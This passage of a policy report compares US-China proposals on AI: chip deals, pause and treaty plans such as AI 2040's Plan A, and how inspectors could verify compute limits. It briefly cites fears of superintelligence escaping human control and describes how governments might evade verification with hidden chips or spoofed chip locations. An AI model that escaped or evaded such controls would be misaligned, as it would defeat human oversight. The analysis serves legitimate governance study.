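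A year's supply of minerals could make Washington more willing to tighten chip controls, because it would have less to fear from doing so. It would be safer for both countries to build matching reserves at the same pace, with minerals for American factories and ordinary chips for Chinese ones. Even then, by making a cut-off less frightening, the reserves would take away some of each country's power to punish the other's next restriction.

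Washington could also trade access to chips for Chinese commitments, for example on inspections or on the security of powerful models. Delivering the chips in instalments would be wise. Suppose China values each quarter's delivery at 1 and could make a one-time gain of 3 by breaking its commitment, which would end the deliveries. If each delivery has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another as long as China complies, China can expect nine more on average and does better by complying. If the chance is 70 percent, it can expect only about 2.3 more and does better by cheating. The two options are equal at 75 percent, so offering chips gives China much less reason to cooperate when it doubts that Washington will keep sending them.

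The United States can end China's access to rented chips in a day, but it can't recall chips or chipmaking machines it has already shipped. Shipped chips do lose value as better ones appear. China probably prefers access that is harder to withdraw, and its limits on H200 imports suggest that offering finished chips alone would gain the United States little in return.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the United States should keep its AI advantage over China because AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. The biggest American technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on this infrastructure in 2026. On this view, selling chips to China gives away the main benefit of that investment. Trading chips for a Chinese commitment would make sense only if the commitment mattered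 more than the lost lead and Washington could verify it.

### Slowing down together

Several proposals would limit AI development itself. The strictest come from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit.

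The draft admits that its terms would end the United States' lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but argues that racing to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slower path to superintelligence, called Plan A. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would first declare their computing power and pause all new training while they negotiated. They would then move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both could inspect.

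Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, says companies would then resume training under a shared limit on AI capability, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, companies would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using it for safety research. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

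Plan A allows AI to advance, arguing that a ban would probably not last. The longer the two countries wait, the more time they have to quarrel, build hidden projects or find ways to train dangerous AI with fewer chips.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a smaller proposal in 2026, under which the United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once AI began to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would decide when this had happened, using measures such as test results and investment. During the month, Washington would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other urgent subjects. Countries that verifiably paused their own AI development could send delegates.

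A one-month pause would need much less trust than Plan A, because the American lead is probably several months long. It would also give politicians a clear moment to act in an otherwise gradual change. But MacAskill expects Washington to make most of the decisions, so China might see little reason to stop its own projects in exchange for a seat at the negotiations. The panel would be under great pressure, since every government would learn from its announcement that a race might soon be decided. A month is very little time to negotiate treaties, so most of the drafting would have to happen beforehand.

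Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that would attract China to Plan A, better algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman cites the plan's own estimates, which are only a 3 to 15 percent chance that it happens and a 48 percent chance that such an agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. The second figure equals about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant.

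One reply is that Chinese companies are already close behind, so Washington would be giving up a lead of only months in return for more safety. This will persuade only people who think the danger from AI itself is large. A separate problem, raised in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that Plan A describes in detail how the two countries would watch each other but not how they would make decisions. If both had to agree before raising the ceiling, either could keep it in place forever, but if either could raise it alone, it would not limit either country.

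### How could inspectors check?

Better monitoring can make restraint worthwhile even for a government that is tempted to race. In the supporters' version of the racing game, mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing 2 and racing alone 4. A government that secretly races gets 4 only until its rival finds out and races too. If that takes a fraction *f* of the period, cheating is worth 4*f* + 2(1 − *f*), or 2 + 2*f*, which is less than 3 whenever *f* is below one half. Inspections could therefore deter cheating even if they took some time to detect it, as long as the head start was too short to be decisive.

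Most proposals focus on chips because chips are physical objects. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that leading AI needs enormous computing power and that the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Monitoring could work in five steps.

1. **Count new chips.** Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced AI chips could record each chip's serial number and destination.
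2. **Find existing chips.** Sales records would show where most of them went. Inspectors could then check samples. If 1 percent of the chips at a large site were missing, checking 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it.
3. **Confirm where they are.** A chip could answer a coded signal from a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.
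4. **Watch the buildings.** FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how satellite pictures can help outsiders follow construction and operation. A leading chip and its cooling need about as much electricity as an American home, so a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide.
5. **Check what the chips are doing.** Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users needs only small groups. Devices on the network cables could detect the difference. Inspectors could also rerun a random part of the recorded work in a data centre that both countries trusted, and learn only whether the records were accurate.

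The fifth step is the hardest because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding good answers, which can look a lot like ordinary use. The equipment would also have to protect military and commercial secrets while proving that nobody had cheated.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten possible methods by how much they require from the country under suspicion. Inspections need that country's permission, unlike satellites and spies, and some methods need special hardware. The methods that reveal the most about AI training tend to need both access and hardware.

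In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules for data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious work. They reached this fairly hopeful conclusion despite assuming that developers could train models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly. They were much less hopeful about AI weapons, where even five years of work would allow only limited checks because armed forces will not want inspectors examining the software in their drones.

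Friedman reports that, according to Plan A, much of the necessary work had not started or was behind schedule. Plan A still projects near-complete monitoring within about three years.

### Hidden sites and better algorithms

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It also estimates that if a government hid the rest and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, gaining a decisive advantage would take more than ten years.

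That estimate depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. The table shows how long a project with 1.5 percent of today's computing power would take to become able to train a forbidden system if it obtained every new algorithm but no more chips.

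| Share of today's computing power that the system would need now | If the need halves every 8 months | If it halves every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 years | 12 years |
| 10% | Just under 2 years | 5½ years |
| 1.5% | None | None |

Plan A therefore tries to slow the improvement of algorithms too. One reader responding to the AI Futures Project wanted to go further by restricting what researchers may publish and stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could each use it in secret. But publishing all research would help hidden projects and criminals as well.

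More efficient algorithms would probably make limits on computing power ineffective eventually. But several extra years could be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control advanced AI. The limits would be much less useful if governments treated the delay as a solution.

### Lessons from earlier treaties

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and exports of sensitive technology. The cases show the danger of relying on promises alone. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years until defectors exposed its weapons programme. The United States later rejected a verification plan, partly to protect companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

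Inspections are better at checking known sites than at finding unknown ones. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Verifying an AI agreement would therefore require spies and whistleblower protection as well as monitored data centres.

Other agreements failed although the monitoring worked. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left it in 2018 because the Trump administration thought the terms were too weak. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases for many years. Russia suspended the last of these treaties in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. Sensors in data centres likewise could not prevent a government from leaving an AI agreement it no longer wanted.

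An agreement on AI would also have to change quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls among 42 countries, needs every member's consent to update its lists, and Russia has blocked changes. A limit on training runs could avoid this problem by tightening automatically each year unless both governments agreed otherwise.

Friedman draws a similar political lesson and recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. The two countries might begin by inspecting a few civilian data centres to test the equipment before either depended on it. This may be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away, but inspectors would need some of that experience before they could enforce a larger agreement.

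Public support for stricter limits crosses party lines in the United States. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, among those who want to prohibit superintelligence. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted the idea. The last column of the table below shows the position in early December 2026.

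| Proposal | Danger addressed | Trust needed | Can the other side verify it? | Political support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI incident channel** | Misreading an accident | Low | Partly | Both governments have agreed to it, without public details |
| **Notice of military AI tests** | Accidents and misreading | Fairly low | Yes for large outdoor tests, no for software | No public plan, but regular military talks could take it up |
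| **Wider limits on AI in nuclear command** | Launch by mistake | Moderate | Hardly | Agreement on human control of the decision only |
| **Shared testing methods and safety research** | Unsafe systems | Low for methods, high for joint tests | Mostly | Bessent favours comparing methods; China has not publicly accepted |
| **Narrow, predictable controls** | Fear of losing trade | Moderate | Yes, though future rules remain uncertain | China wants fewer controls; many in Congress want more |
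| **Supply assurances** | Fear of losing trade | Moderate, lower with reserves | Yes | A truce until 10 January 2027 |
| **Chips in return for commitments** | Fear of losing trade; racing | Fairly high | Deliveries yes, commitments only in some cases | Doubtful in Congress; Beijing limits chip imports |
| **One-month pause and convention** | Racing | Low for Washington, higher for Beijing | Partly | Neither government has adopted it |
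| **Limits on the largest training runs** | Racing; unsafe systems | Very high | Not yet, perhaps after five years of work | Some public support; neither government has adopted it |
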